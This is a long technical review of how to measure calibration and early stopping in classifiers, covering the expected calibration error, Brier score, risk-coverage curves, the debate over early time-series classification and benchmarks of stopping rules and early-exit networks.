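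Narrow bins can make a well-calibrated classifier look miscalibrated because each bin may hold few labels. If a bin holds one label at 80% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 when the label is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. A perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences are all close to 80% would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.32 with one label in each bin. With 100 labels in each bin, chance would still produce an ECE of about 0.03.

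*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the apparent error, so any upward bias comes from having too few labels in each bin. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias of a closely related measure, which squares the gaps, becomes negligible in large test sets only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of cases, so a test set eight times as large would have twice as many bins.

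The choice of bins can change which classifier appears better calibrated. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, saved versions of a small image network at many points in its training and tested them on 5,000 photographs. When they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, the relation between accuracy and calibration error reversed. 2,000 bins is extreme for 5,000 photographs, but they cite earlier studies in which changing the number of bins also reversed conclusions about which networks were better calibrated.

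They explain the reversal by showing that the ECE can penalize accurate probabilities. Suppose 1,000 patients have true risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A classifier that reported every risk exactly would have an ECE of about 0.33 if each patient had a separate bin. One that reported 50% for everyone would have an ECE of about 0.01, because all patients would share a bin and the errors would average out. Lu and colleagues propose a measure based on squared gaps that rewards accurate probabilities, and in their experiments it ranked networks consistently across different numbers of bins. Their guarantee about rankings covers only classifiers that are close to calibrated, so it may not help with a badly overconfident one.

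Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without bins. They use part of the test set to learn a correction for the classifier's confidence, then measure how much the correction helps on the rest. If the classifier is already calibrated, no correction can help on average. A poor correction recovers only part of the error, so the method tends to underestimate it.

They compared methods on 176 two-category classifiers, using labels drawn from known probabilities so that they could calculate the true error. Most methods that learn a correction and measure the error on the same cases, as the ECE does, overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials. Versions of the new method did so in 13% to 34%. But an ECE with equal numbers of labels in each bin was about as accurate as the new method's default version at estimating the average absolute gap. Most of the classifiers were already well calibrated,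 with a median true error of 0.012, so the comparison provides less evidence about severe overconfidence. *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of methods for correcting confidence, reports that no estimator of calibration error is widely considered satisfactory among specialists.

More complex binning doesn't help when nearly all the confidences are the same. If a classifier gives every label 99% confidence, its ECE is 99% minus its accuracy. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) therefore shows a calibration plot alongside the ECE, and estimates the uncertainty of both by recalculating them on 1,000 random resamples of the test data.

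### Brier score and log loss

The ECE doesn't measure how well a classifier distinguishes between categories. The spam filter Roitman describes, which gives every message the base rate of 60% as its probability, has an ECE of 0. The Brier score and log loss also reflect how well the probabilities separate the categories.

For two categories, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of spam and the outcome, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. Lower scores are better. The 60% filter scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A better filter might give some messages a 90% probability of spam and the rest 10%, and be calibrated in both groups. Its ECE would also be 0, but its Brier score would be 0.09. With more than two categories, the usual Brier score adds up the squared differences for every category.

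Log loss is the cross-entropy loss used in training, averaged over test cases. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident errors more heavily.

| Probability given to the wrong category | Brier score for this case | Log loss for this case |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The two-category Brier score can't exceed 1, but log loss has no maximum, so a few extremely confident errors can dominate the average. If the classifier gives the true category a probability of zero, log loss is infinite. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, avoids this by raising any probability below $10^{-15}$ to that value, which limits the loss from one case to about 34.5.

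Both measures are proper scoring rules, so a classifier gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. They also respond to the early errors that the ECE missed. In the example with 80 easy cases and 20 early ones, the Brier score can be calculated from each label's confidence and whether the label was right. It is 0.0475 if all 100 labels have 95% confidence, and falls to 0.0375 if the easy labels have 100% and the early ones 75%.

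A single Brier score is hard to interpret. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a score of 0.15 might be the best possible on a difficult problem or a poor result on an easy one. A lower score also doesn't prove better calibration, because it may come from better separation of the categories. The scores are most useful for comparing classifiers on the same test cases.

### Does withholding uncertain labels remove the errors?

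An engineer who plans to send uncertain cases to a person can use the risk-coverage curve to check whether the wrong labels have lower confidence than the right ones. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier labels, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the curve as the result of trying every threshold.

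In the example with 200 labels, a threshold of 90% keeps only the 100 labels at 95% confidence, so coverage is 50%. The risk is 20%, compared with 27.5% for all 200 labels. Withholding the other labels therefore helps, but the risk is still higher than the 5% that 95% confidence implies.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidences. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) compares two classifiers that are both right 65% of the time, one reporting 65% confidence and the other 99%. Any ranking-based measure gives them the same score, although the overconfident one's answers would pass almost any confidence threshold. A calibration measure is therefore needed alongside the curve.

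Researchers often summarize the curve by its area, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. Suppose one of four labels is wrong. If it has the lowest confidence, the risks are 0, 0, 0 and 25% as coverage rises, and the average is about 6%. If it has the highest confidence, the risks are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and the average is 52%, so the area weights highly confident errors heavily. A variant that divides the errors by all cases, including those without a label, gives 6% and 25% in these two cases. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) prefers the ordinary area because it gives more weight to the most confident labels, but found that the two measures usually ranked methods similarly.

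The area under the risk-coverage curve has weaknesses. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical curves even though one makes its more harmful errors with higher confidence. A missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy count the same if they have the same confidence rank. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a method can have a good area because it does well at 50–70% coverage, yet do worse than another method at 80%. A hospital with enough doctors to review 20% of cases needs to know the risk at 80% coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage as well as the area.

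The area also depends on how it is calculated. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divided its data into five parts, tested on each in turn, and corrected the confidences separately for each test. It notes that the area for the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate areas.

### Scoring that allows "I don't know"

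Ordinary accuracy gives a classifier no reason to withhold a label, since a wrong guess scores the same as no answer. A scoring rule can change this by giving one point for a right answer, taking away $c$ points for a wrong one, and giving zero for "I don't know". If the probability of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 1, answering pays above a probability of 50%. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%.

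The penalty can change which classifier looks better. Suppose one classifier labels all 100 cases and gets 85 right, while another labels 80, gets 78 right and abstains on the other 20. The first has the higher accuracy, at 85% against 78%. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the first scores 85 − 45 = 40 points and the second scores 78 − 6 = 72.

This kind of scoring also penalizes overconfidence. With a penalty of 9, a classifier that reports 95% confidence will answer. If it is right only 80% of the time, it loses an average of one point per answer, whereas abstaining would have lost it nothing. The result depends on the penalty, so evaluators have to base it on how much harm an error actually does, and they may need different penalties for missed cases and false alarms. They also have to provide the penalty value to the classifier, or to the engineer who sets its threshold, before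 the test, because otherwise the score partly reflects how well someone guessed it.

### Accuracy against delay

Early classification needs measures that include time. Earliness is the average share of the sequence that the classifier uses before it gives a label. The name is confusing because a lower value means an earlier label. For $n$ sequences of length $T$, with labels at times $t_i$,

$$\mathrm{Earliness} = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i.$$

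Some researchers combine earliness with accuracy in a harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{HM} = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{Accuracy} \times (1-\mathrm{Earliness})}{\mathrm{Accuracy} + (1-\mathrm{Earliness})}$$

Suppose one hospital monitor is right 90% of the time after half of each recording, and a faster monitor is right 70% of the time after a fifth. The harmonic mean of accuracy and the fraction of the recording left unused is 0.64 for the first monitor and 0.75 for the faster one, so the faster one looks better. A monitor that used the whole recording would score 0 even if it never made a mistake. The score weighs accuracy against time without regard to the consequences of errors and delays in the hospital.

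Average cost adds a penalty for misclassification and a penalty for delay in each case, then averages the totals. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for waiting for the whole recording, with proportionally smaller penalties for shorter waits. The slower monitor has an average cost of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the faster one 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32. If the penalty for waiting for the whole recording is 1 instead, the slower monitor's average cost is 0.60 and the faster one's is 0.50, so the faster monitor is better.

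Renault and colleagues regard average cost as the most appropriate measure for early classification, but complain that researchers don't always state the costs clearly. They criticize the usual assumption that all errors cost the same and that delay costs rise at a constant rate. Missing a critical fault in a machine can cost far more than an unnecessary repair, and the cost of delay may accelerate. They recommend testing methods under a range of costs and comparing them with simple alternatives, such as always classifying at the first measurement or always waiting for the last.

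### Counting the cases lost by stopping early

Neither earliness nor average cost shows how many errors waiting would have corrected. The accuracy gap does. Ringel, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control*, define it as the share of cases that a classifier gets right with the full input but wrong when it stops early. In symbols, with $Y$ for the true category,

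$$\mathrm{Gap} = \mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}_{\text{full}} = Y \text{ and } \hat{Y}_{\text{early}} \neq Y).$$

The rate of anticipatory errors is the share of cases that a classifier gets wrong when stopped early but would have gotten right if it had kept running. It differs from the drop in accuracy because the classifier would also have changed some correct early labels to wrong ones. If 60 cases in 1,000 are wrong only because the classifier stopped early, and 40 are right only for that reason, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, but the rate of anticipatory errors is 6%.

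An overall gap can hide poor performance on the earliest decisions, so Ringel and colleagues also measure the gap among cases that stopped by time $t$. This gap is the number of cases lost by then divided by the number that had stopped. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 cases as follows.

| When the classifier stopped | Cases | Cases lost by stopping | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 30 | 30% |
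| Later | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| At any time | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The overall gap of 6% would satisfy a limit of 10%, even though stopping early made nearly a third of the earliest labels wrong. Ringel and colleagues saw the same pattern in a reading test for a language model. Their stopping rule kept the overall gap below 10%, but the gap among the earliest answers still tended to exceed that level, so they developed a rule that also limits the early gap.

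Combining the accuracy gap with the stopping threshold can reveal overconfidence, although the gap itself doesn't include confidence. Suppose the classifier in the table stops only at 90% confidence or more. At least 30 of its 100 early labels were wrong, so its accuracy on those 100 was at most 70%, and it was overconfident by at least 20 points.

The same comparison works for an early-exit network, with the final layer providing the full label. For a language model, a researcher can ask for an answer partway through its reasoning and compare it with the final one. Calibration at each exit is not enough to judge whether an early-exit network stops at the right point. Suppose an exit gives 100 labels at 70% confidence and 30 are wrong. The exit is calibrated, but the network should continue if later layers would correct all 30 errors, whereas continuing wastes computation if they would correct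 none. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* therefore proposes a score that also depends on whether later exits could give the right label.

Measuring the accuracy gap requires the complete input, which a system in use may never collect. If a scanner stops early to reduce a patient's radiation exposure, nobody can check what the rest of the scan would have shown. Treatment after an alarm can also change later readings. Engineers therefore usually have to measure the gap on complete recordings collected before the classifier influences any decisions.

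### What a report on a high-stakes classifier should state

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, argues that suitable measures already exist for most language-model benchmarks, but researchers lack a shared practice of reporting them. For a high-stakes classifier, expected calibration error (ECE) alone would not be enough. An evaluation report should include a reliability diagram with the number of labels in each bin, explain how the engineer chose the bins, and show whether a different choice would change the conclusion. It should also compare the classifier's Brier score or log loss with that of a simple alternative, such as always reporting the base rate.

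The report should state the threshold the system will use, the share of cases above it, and the error rate among them. It should count missed cases and false alarms separately and give the penalties assigned to errors and delay. For a classifier that can stop early, it should also report how much accuracy is lost by stopping early and how well calibrated the earliest labels are. These figures depend on the test cases, so the report should say where the cases came from, how common each category was, and how closely they match the cases the system will process in use.

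Accuracy measured on a small group of cases needs a margin of error. If a classifier gives 20 early labels 95% confidence and 15 are right, its observed accuracy is 75%, with a standard 95% interval of about 53% to 89%. The classifier is probably overconfident on such cases, but its confidence could exceed its accuracy by anywhere from 6 to 42 points. An engineer can narrow this range by collecting more early decisions, but not by adding thousands of easy cases to the test set.

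## Experiments on classifiers that label incomplete data

Unlike Wald's test, most programs for early classification have to learn from complete recordings that people have labelled. They estimate both the category of a new recording and the best moment to name it. Researchers have published dozens of these methods, and in 2021 a dispute began over whether good results on the usual test data carry over to use outside the laboratory.

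### How a program learns when to stop

Engineers usually cut each training recording at 20 points (5% of its length, 10% and so on) and train a separate classifier for each length. In use, the program gives the measurements so far (a prefix) to the classifier for that length. It then applies a stopping rule to either release the label or wait for more measurements. Renault and colleagues call this design separable because engineers can replace the stopping rule and keep the classifiers.

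Training a classifier on shortened data can improve its accuracy on incomplete data. Hossain and Gani (2026), in *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, used satellite data to classify the fates of meltwater lakes in Greenland. When they gave the radar component of an existing classifier, trained on full seasons, data only up to May 1, it labelled 21% of 200 lakes correctly, less than the 25% expected from guessing among the four outcomes. A classifier that they trained on data up to May 1 was right about 52% of the time.

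For a plain confidence threshold, an engineer can try a few dozen values on the training recordings and keep the one with the lowest average cost. A slightly richer rule, known simply as Stopping Rule, releases the label when

$$\gamma_1 p_1 + \gamma_2 p_2 + \gamma_3 \frac{t}{T} > 0,$$

where $p_1$ is the highest probability, $p_2$ is its lead over the second highest, and $t/T$ is the share of the recording that has passed. Training sets the three weights.

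For each of the 20 lengths, TEASER has a second program that checks whether a prediction looks trustworthy. This program has learned what the classifier's probabilities look like when the label is right. TEASER gives a label once it has passed this check at one to five consecutive points, depending on training. If three are needed, and "deteriorating" passes at minute 2, fails at minute 3 and passes at minutes 4, 5 and 6, TEASER gives the label at minute 6. A single high score is then not enough, but the three scores aren't independent, because each one uses all the measurements behind the one before.

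ECONOMY and CALIMERA delay a label when waiting is expected to reduce the combined penalty for errors and delay. A recent version of ECONOMY groups the training recordings by how confident the classifier was at each point, and estimates how confidence and errors usually develop from there. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.02 for each minute of delay, and a hospital monitor has 70% confidence in its label at minute 3. Labelling now has an expected penalty of 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36. If similar training recordings had an error rate of 15% by minute 5, waiting until then would have an expected penalty of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the program waits. Now suppose the confidence is 70% at minute 8, and the error rate usually falls only to 28% by minute 10. The expected penalty is 0.46 for labelling at once and 0.48 for waiting, so the program gives the label, whereas a fixed confidence threshold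 would treat both cases the same way.

CALIMERA predicts loss instead of confidence. It uses a regression to estimate the difference between the loss from labelling now and the lowest loss from labelling at any later point, and gives the label when it predicts no lower loss later.

All these rules assume that new recordings will continue as the training recordings did.

### "Cat" and "catalogue"

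Wu and colleagues argue that this assumption is usually false. Most researchers test their methods on the UCR archive, a public collection in which the recordings in a dataset generally have the same length and line up in time. Each recording also belongs to one of the categories being tested, whereas most of the continuous stream from a microphone or heart monitor belongs to none of them.

Wu and colleagues describe a "prefix problem", in which a pattern begins like the target and turns into something else. A program trained to tell recordings of the word "cat" from recordings of "dog" can do this well from the first part of each word, but "catalogue" and "dogmatic" begin the same way. They made up a ten-word sentence, with words such as "Cathy" and "catechism", that would set off six false alarms. The program could withdraw each label a moment later, but a user who waits to see whether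 that happens gains nothing from an early label.

The "inclusion problem" arises when part of a target pattern often occurs on its own. A program can tell "lightweight" from "paperweight" after the first syllable or so, so it will raise a false alarm whenever someone says "light" or "paper". Such fragments can be far more common than the full pattern.

The "homophone problem" occurs when an unrelated event produces the same shape from beginning to end, just as "flour" sounds like "flower". To show that this happens with measurements too, Wu and colleagues used GunPoint, a dataset that tracks the right hand of actors who either draw a gun or point a finger. They picked two of its recordings at random and looked for similar shapes in an hour of eye movements, eight hours of insect behaviour, and a random walk of about 17 million steps. Each search found a shape that resembled one of the recordings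 more closely than the two recordings resembled each other. A search through millions of steps has many chances to find a match, but so does a monitor that runs all day.

They also placed GunPoint gestures between long random walks and ran TEASER on the combined data. It raised thousands of false alarms for every correct one. They report this in a single sentence, without a table or the length of the walks, so it is weak evidence about the rate in any real use. Still, the rate in this test is far higher than a user could tolerate. In their example, cleaning up after foaming in a distillation column costs $1,000 and an engineer can prevent it for $200, so acting on the alarms breaks even only if one in five is real.

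### Data that come from the future

Another objection is that researchers have z-normalized most UCR datasets, which means they subtracted the average of each complete recording from its values and divided the results by its standard deviation. Nobody can do this to a recording that is still coming in.

The procedure can also reveal information about later measurements. Suppose a hand rests at height 10 for two measurements. In one recording it then rises to 30 and stays there, giving 10, 10, 30, 30. In another it twitches, giving 10, 10, 14, 10. After z-normalization of each whole recording, the first begins with −1, −1 and the second with −0.58, −0.58. A classifier can tell them apart after one measurement, although the hand has not yet moved in either.

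Wu and colleagues tested six early-classification algorithms without this help by shifting each GunPoint test recording up or down by a random amount between −1 and 1, about as much as tilting the camera by 1.9 degrees. Each algorithm lost between 18 and 37 percentage points of accuracy. The most accurate one fell from 95.3% to 58.7%, on a task with only two categories. An ordinary classifier that waits for the whole recording would lose no accuracy, because it can normalize the recording again and remove the shift. TEASER was not among the six, and Wu and colleagues say it doesn't have this flaw.

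GunPoint may also make early methods look better than they are because its recordings contain padding. Keogh helped create the dataset in 2003, using a metronome that beeped every five seconds. The actors took about two seconds over each gesture and then rested their hands. Most of the difference between the categories comes from fumbling with the holster at the start, so a program that stops halfway through mostly skips the part where the hand is at rest. Many other UCR datasets have similar padding.

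### The reply

Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021) answer in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful* that a trained stopping rule learns which prefixes are ambiguous. If "cat" is often the start of "cattle" in the training data, the program waits for the next syllable.

A classifier that labels a word before it is complete can be overconfident if its training data omit other words that begin the same way. If the training set consists of 100 recordings of "cat" and 100 of "dog", the classifier will report nearly 100% confidence after the first sound of "cat", because every training recording that began this way was "cat". If four out of five words that begin this way in ordinary speech are other words, it will be right only 20% of the time. If the training set had included those words in the same proportions as ordinary speech, labeled "other", the classifier could have reported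 20% confidence in "cat" and waited for more of the word.

A rule that weighs errors against delay does no better without the look-alikes. Since all the recordings with nearly 100% confidence turned out to be "cat", ECONOMY would calculate no benefit from waiting. Waiting also wouldn't fix the error while the program has only two categories, because it would have to label "cattle" as "cat" or "dog" even after processing the whole word. The error becomes anticipatory only once the engineer adds the missing category.

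Achenchabe and colleagues also limit early classification to labeling an entire series that has a beginning and an end. In a footnote, they distinguish this from finding a pattern inside a longer stream, and they list streams among the open challenges. Some uses have a clear beginning. Wu and colleagues mention a game controller whose user holds down a button while making a gesture, and a Greenland lake has a melt season. An alarm that monitors a patient around the clock has no such starting point, and the prefix and inclusion problems still apply to it.

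Homophones, different events that look the same to the end, also remain a problem because more waiting can't separate them. An engineer would need another sensor, or at least a confidence estimate that accounts for how rare the target is. Achenchabe and colleagues call one of the word examples far-fetched, but they don't discuss the search through eye movements and random walks. Wu and colleagues accept that homophones affect ordinary classification as well.

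Wu and colleagues disagree with Achenchabe and colleagues less about costs than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues ridicule a paper that promised earlier treatment for heart patients by classifying a heartbeat after 64% of its length. A beat lasts about half a second, so the doctor would hear 0.18 seconds sooner. Achenchabe and colleagues reply that delay has almost no cost in that case, so a proper rule would wait. But half an hour can be critical when starting up a power station before a peak in demand. The total cost of errors and delay matters, not the share of the recording that a method skips. Wu and colleagues also want any definition of the task to include the costs of false alarms and missed cases. But they note that the few methods with built-in costs had been tested only on UCR data, with no estimate of the costs in any real use.

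Achenchabe and colleagues concede that z-normalization casts doubt on some published results. They point out that normalization matters mainly for methods that compare shapes by distance, and that many others, including ECONOMY and Stopping Rule, don't need it. They recommend dropping normalized datasets from comparisons. An engineer can therefore meet this objection by choosing methods and test sets that it doesn't affect.

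The reply contains no experiment. Wu and colleagues knew of no early-classification algorithm in real-world use. Achenchabe and colleagues cite several papers on applications and say that other systems are confidential or still in development, a claim outsiders can't check.

### A shared test of the stopping rules

Until recently, a new method might look better than an old one only because it used a better classifier. Renault and colleagues removed this difference by pairing every stopping rule with MiniROCKET, a fast classifier that is among the most accurate for time series. They report nine methods but list eight, including two versions of TEASER. They added three simple baselines: labeling at the first opportunity, always waiting for the end, and using a fixed confidence threshold.

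The experiments tested all of these methods on 77 UCR datasets, with different weights for errors and delay. When all errors carried the same penalty and the penalty for delay rose steadily, four rules did best: Stopping Rule, ECONOMY, CALIMERA and the plain threshold. At seven of the ten weightings, labelling immediately or waiting for the end of the recording beat most of the other methods. Some published rules can't adjust to these weights. One of them, ECDIRE, stopped about halfway through the recordings at every weighting, with an accuracy of about 77%.

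Renault and colleagues then penalized a missed case 100 times as heavily as a false alarm and let the penalty for delay grow exponentially. On a new collection of 34 datasets that had not been z-normalized, ECONOMY did best overall, and the plain threshold dropped out of the top group but still did well. They explain that the delay penalty rose sharply only after about 60% of the recording, and by then the threshold had usually stopped the program. With the same penalties on the older UCR datasets, CALIMERA came first at every weighting, so the best rule depends on the data as well as the penalties.

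The main tests calibrated the classifiers with Platt scaling, which fits a curve on held-out cases to turn a classifier's scores into probabilities. Without it, both CALIMERA and the threshold rule had significantly higher costs at the weighting Renault and colleagues examined most closely, though they describe the threshold rule's loss as mild in one place and heavy in another. Poor calibration can cause errors when a program applies one threshold to 20 separately trained classifiers. If the classifier for the first minute gives a probability of 92% when it is right 70% of the time, a threshold of 90% lets it mislabel cases that later classifiers, which have more data, would have got right. The researchers measured only the total cost, so their result doesn't show how many extra errors this caused.

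To test whether normalization inflates scores by leaking information from the future, the researchers also ran the methods on z-normalized copies of the new datasets. If it did, the methods should have done better on the copies. All but one did slightly worse, and for two of them the difference was significant. The researchers call the result inconclusive because the early values in these datasets may reveal little about the rest.

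The experiment by Renault and colleagues also measures something different from the GunPoint test. They trained and tested each method on data prepared in the same way, whereas Wu and colleagues took methods designed for normalized data and tested them on shifted recordings, such as a moving camera might produce. A method could therefore gain nothing from the leak and still fail when the camera tilts.

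Steps other than normalization can also bring in future data. Engineers often fill a gap in a recording by drawing a line between the values on either side, or smooth each value by averaging it with those before and after. Hossain and Gani replaced such steps with versions that use only past values, and accuracy on their data fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

The benchmark does not test the prefix problem, because every recording in it has a beginning, an end and a category from the list. For the new collection, the researchers also chose datasets in which classification tends to improve as the recording goes on. This design makes sense for comparing stopping rules, but it provides little evidence about how they would perform on a stream full of look-alikes.

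### Learning the stopping rule by trial

Several of the same researchers later asked whether a program could find a better stopping rule than those people had designed. In *Alert*, Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards of different actions. At about 20 points in each training recording, their system, ALERT, calculates the reward for giving the label then and the reward for waiting. A neural network then learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action from information such as the highest probability, its lead over the second highest, and the time elapsed.

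On 30 datasets, performance varied substantially with the information the network received. A version with a small set of standard features had the best average rank. It did consistently better than traditional rules when some errors were penalized much more than others and the penalty for delay grew rapidly, though whether its advantage was statistically significant depended on the penalties. ALERT learns when to wait from the same kind of training recordings as ECONOMY, so it has no obvious way to anticipate a look-alike missing from those recordings.

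### A guaranteed limit on the accuracy gap

Ringel and colleagues designed a procedure that keeps the accuracy gap below a chosen limit. It needs a calibration set of labelled, complete recordings that were not used in training.

For a hospital that will accept a gap of 10%, the procedure starts with a high confidence threshold, runs the classifier on 1,000 calibration cases with and without the early stop, and counts the cases lost by stopping early. If the true gap were 10%, the count would average about 100 and would be 78 or lower only about 1% of the time. The procedure therefore accepts the threshold only if the count is about 78 or lower. It then lowers the threshold by 0.01 and repeats the test until a threshold fails. The program uses the last threshold that passed.

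The procedure tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, which keeps the chance of accepting any bad threshold at 1%. This guarantees that, for at least 99% of possible calibration sets, the gap on future cases will be no more than 10%. If the procedure instead tested 100 thresholds separately and kept every one that passed, some bad ones would probably pass by luck.

The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a badly overconfident one. If its early labels are unreliable at 90% confidence, the procedure sets a higher threshold or never lets the program stop early. But the procedure doesn't change the confidence, so a doctor may still see 99% beside a label that is right 80% of the time. The gap also excludes cases that the classifier would get wrong even with the complete recording. On one dataset of crops, the classifier was right only 67% of the time with complete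 recordings.

The main assumption is that calibration cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same population. Ringel and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true in practice. The guarantee for a threshold set in one hospital does not extend to another. Similarly, if the calibration set doesn't include "cattle", it gives no protection against errors on that word.

The reading test showed that a 10% limit on the overall gap can still allow a gap of more than 10% among the earliest answers. A stricter procedure limits the gap among all cases that have stopped by each point in time. It sets a separate threshold for each point, using half of the calibration set to propose thresholds and the other half to test them. Testing starts at the last point and works backward, because few cases stop early and a small group provides little evidence. With 100 early cases, the procedure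 can accept a threshold only if at most 3 are lost. With fewer than 44, even losing none isn't enough to show, at the 1% level, that the gap is below 10%.

In the reading test, a language model received a long passage in ten parts and chose among four answers to a question. Ringel and colleagues used 3,073 questions for calibration and 1,536 for testing, and repeated the test with 100 random divisions of the questions. With a limit on the overall gap only, the model read 48% of the passage on average. Under the stricter limit it read 83%, so protecting the earliest answers reduced the saving in reading by about two-thirds.

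The price was lower on five time-series datasets, where both procedures again had a limit of 10%.

| Dataset | Gap among the earliest fifth, overall limit | Gap among the earliest fifth, stricter limit | Share of recording used, overall limit | Share of recording used, stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 17.1% | 5.7% | 58.0% | 45.0% |
| Electrical devices | 11.7% | 3.0% | 47.1% | 55.2% |
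| Handwritten digits | 8.6% | 4.9% | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| Land cover | 8.1% | 6.4% | 20.9% | 21.5% |
| Walking, sitting, standing | 0.4% | 3.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |

Under the overall limit, the gap among the earliest fifth of labels exceeded 10% on two of the five datasets. On the crop dataset, the stricter procedure cut that gap by two-thirds and still stopped sooner. Ringel and colleagues attribute such gains to the stricter procedure's separate thresholds, since the procedure for the overall gap had to use one threshold for the whole recording.

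### Some categories take longer to recognize

Even the stricter procedure combines all categories in one limit, although some of them can't be recognized until late. Hossain and Gani measured this for 1,000 Greenland lakes in the summer of 2019. Experts had sorted the lakes into four equal groups by how they ended the season: the lake drained within days, drained over weeks, froze, or disappeared under snow. The researchers cut the data at 14 dates, trained a new classifier for each, and recorded when each outcome reached an F1 score of 80%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of a category's cases that the classifier finds.)

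| Outcome | First date with F1 of at least 80% |
|---|---|
| Rapid drainage | July 15 |
| Slow drainage | August 1 |
| Buried under snow | September 1 |
| Frozen | September 15 |

A rapid drainage appears suddenly in the satellite record, and later data add little. A lake counts as frozen or buried only if it has not drained, and evidence of that builds up slowly. The same may be true of a monitor that labels patients as "deteriorating" or "stable", since a patient who looks stable at minute 3 still has time to deteriorate.

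TEASER didn't adapt to these differences. Hossain and Gani ran it on the same lakes, and its median decision date was May 15 for all four outcomes, two months before any of them had reached the target. It was right about 60% of the time. It missed half of the frozen lakes and 48% of the slow drainages, but only 23% of the buried lakes, many of which have a distinctive location and radar signal from the start. The researchers' own classifier was right about 95% of the time with data for the whole year. It was a larger model than TEASER's, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that most of TEASER's errors were anticipatory.

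Hossain and Gani conclude that a monitoring system should release different outcomes on different dates. ECDIRE already learns separate safe times for different categories, but its poor performance in the benchmark suggests that choosing these times also requires considering costs.

Hossain and Gani also tested the classifier on new cases. In regions of Greenland that it had not seen in training, both drainage dates stayed the same and the date for buried lakes moved to September 15. The classifier did much worse on lakes from the summer of 2018, where it reached the target only for buried lakes, and not until October 31. About half of the loss in accuracy arose because the 2018 labels came from another program instead of from experts, and the rest came from the change of season. An engineer who always released rapid-drainage labels on July 15 would have released less reliable ones in 2018.

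## Experiments on networks that stop computing early

Anticipatory errors are easier to study in early-exit networks than in early classification, because the network has its whole input and an engineer can always run the remaining layers afterwards.

### Blocks, exits and a threshold

An early-exit network is an ordinary network whose layers are divided into consecutive blocks, with a small classifier, called an exit, after each block. *Shallow-Deep Networks* places six exits at the points where about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the computation is complete. The first block processes the picture, and the first exit turns the result into a probability for each category. If the highest probability is above a threshold, the network outputs that category and stops. Otherwise the second block processes the first block's output, and the network repeats the check at the second exit.

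Suppose half of all pictures leave at the first exit and 30% at the third, while the other 20% run to the end. The average picture then needs 0.5 × 15% + 0.3 × 45% + 0.2 × 100% = 41% of the full computation. The exits themselves add very little to the computation.

### A confident mistake at layer 5

*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024) shows how the confidence threshold can fail. The researchers attached an exit to every layer of an image network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and gave it an easy picture of a snake with nothing distracting in the background. With a threshold of 0.75, the network stopped at layer 5, the first layer confident enough, and labelled the picture incorrectly. Other layers labelled it correctly, so this looks like an anticipatory error. The researchers chose the picture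 as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

They also measured overconfidence at each layer of an eight-layer network and found that the expected calibration error grew with depth. But Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) argue in *Know What You Don't Know* that the earliest exits are the most vulnerable, because they work with cruder features. Even if the early exits are better calibrated, they may do more harm, because a confident mistake there prevents all the later layers from running.

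### When the extra layers do harm

More computation can also turn a correct label into a wrong one. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, a 2019 conference paper, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras counted how often this happened in four kinds of image network. They used three collections of small photographs: CIFAR-10 (10 categories), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200).

| Photographs | Right at some exit before the end | Right at some exit, wrong at the end | Computation an ideal rule would save |
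|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 4% | 73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81% | 13% | 55% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 69% | 14% | 40% |

In some networks, up to half of all errors occurred because later layers changed a correct label to a wrong one. In one case, the first exit recognized a banana by its overall shape, but the full network labelled it ice cream, apparently because of the exposed top of the fruit. The researchers also tested a network sabotaged to label almost any picture as a dog if it had a small white square in the corner. The full network labelled only 12% of the marked pictures correctly. With early exits and a threshold of 0.8, it labelled 84% correctly, because the sabotage had little effect until the later layers.

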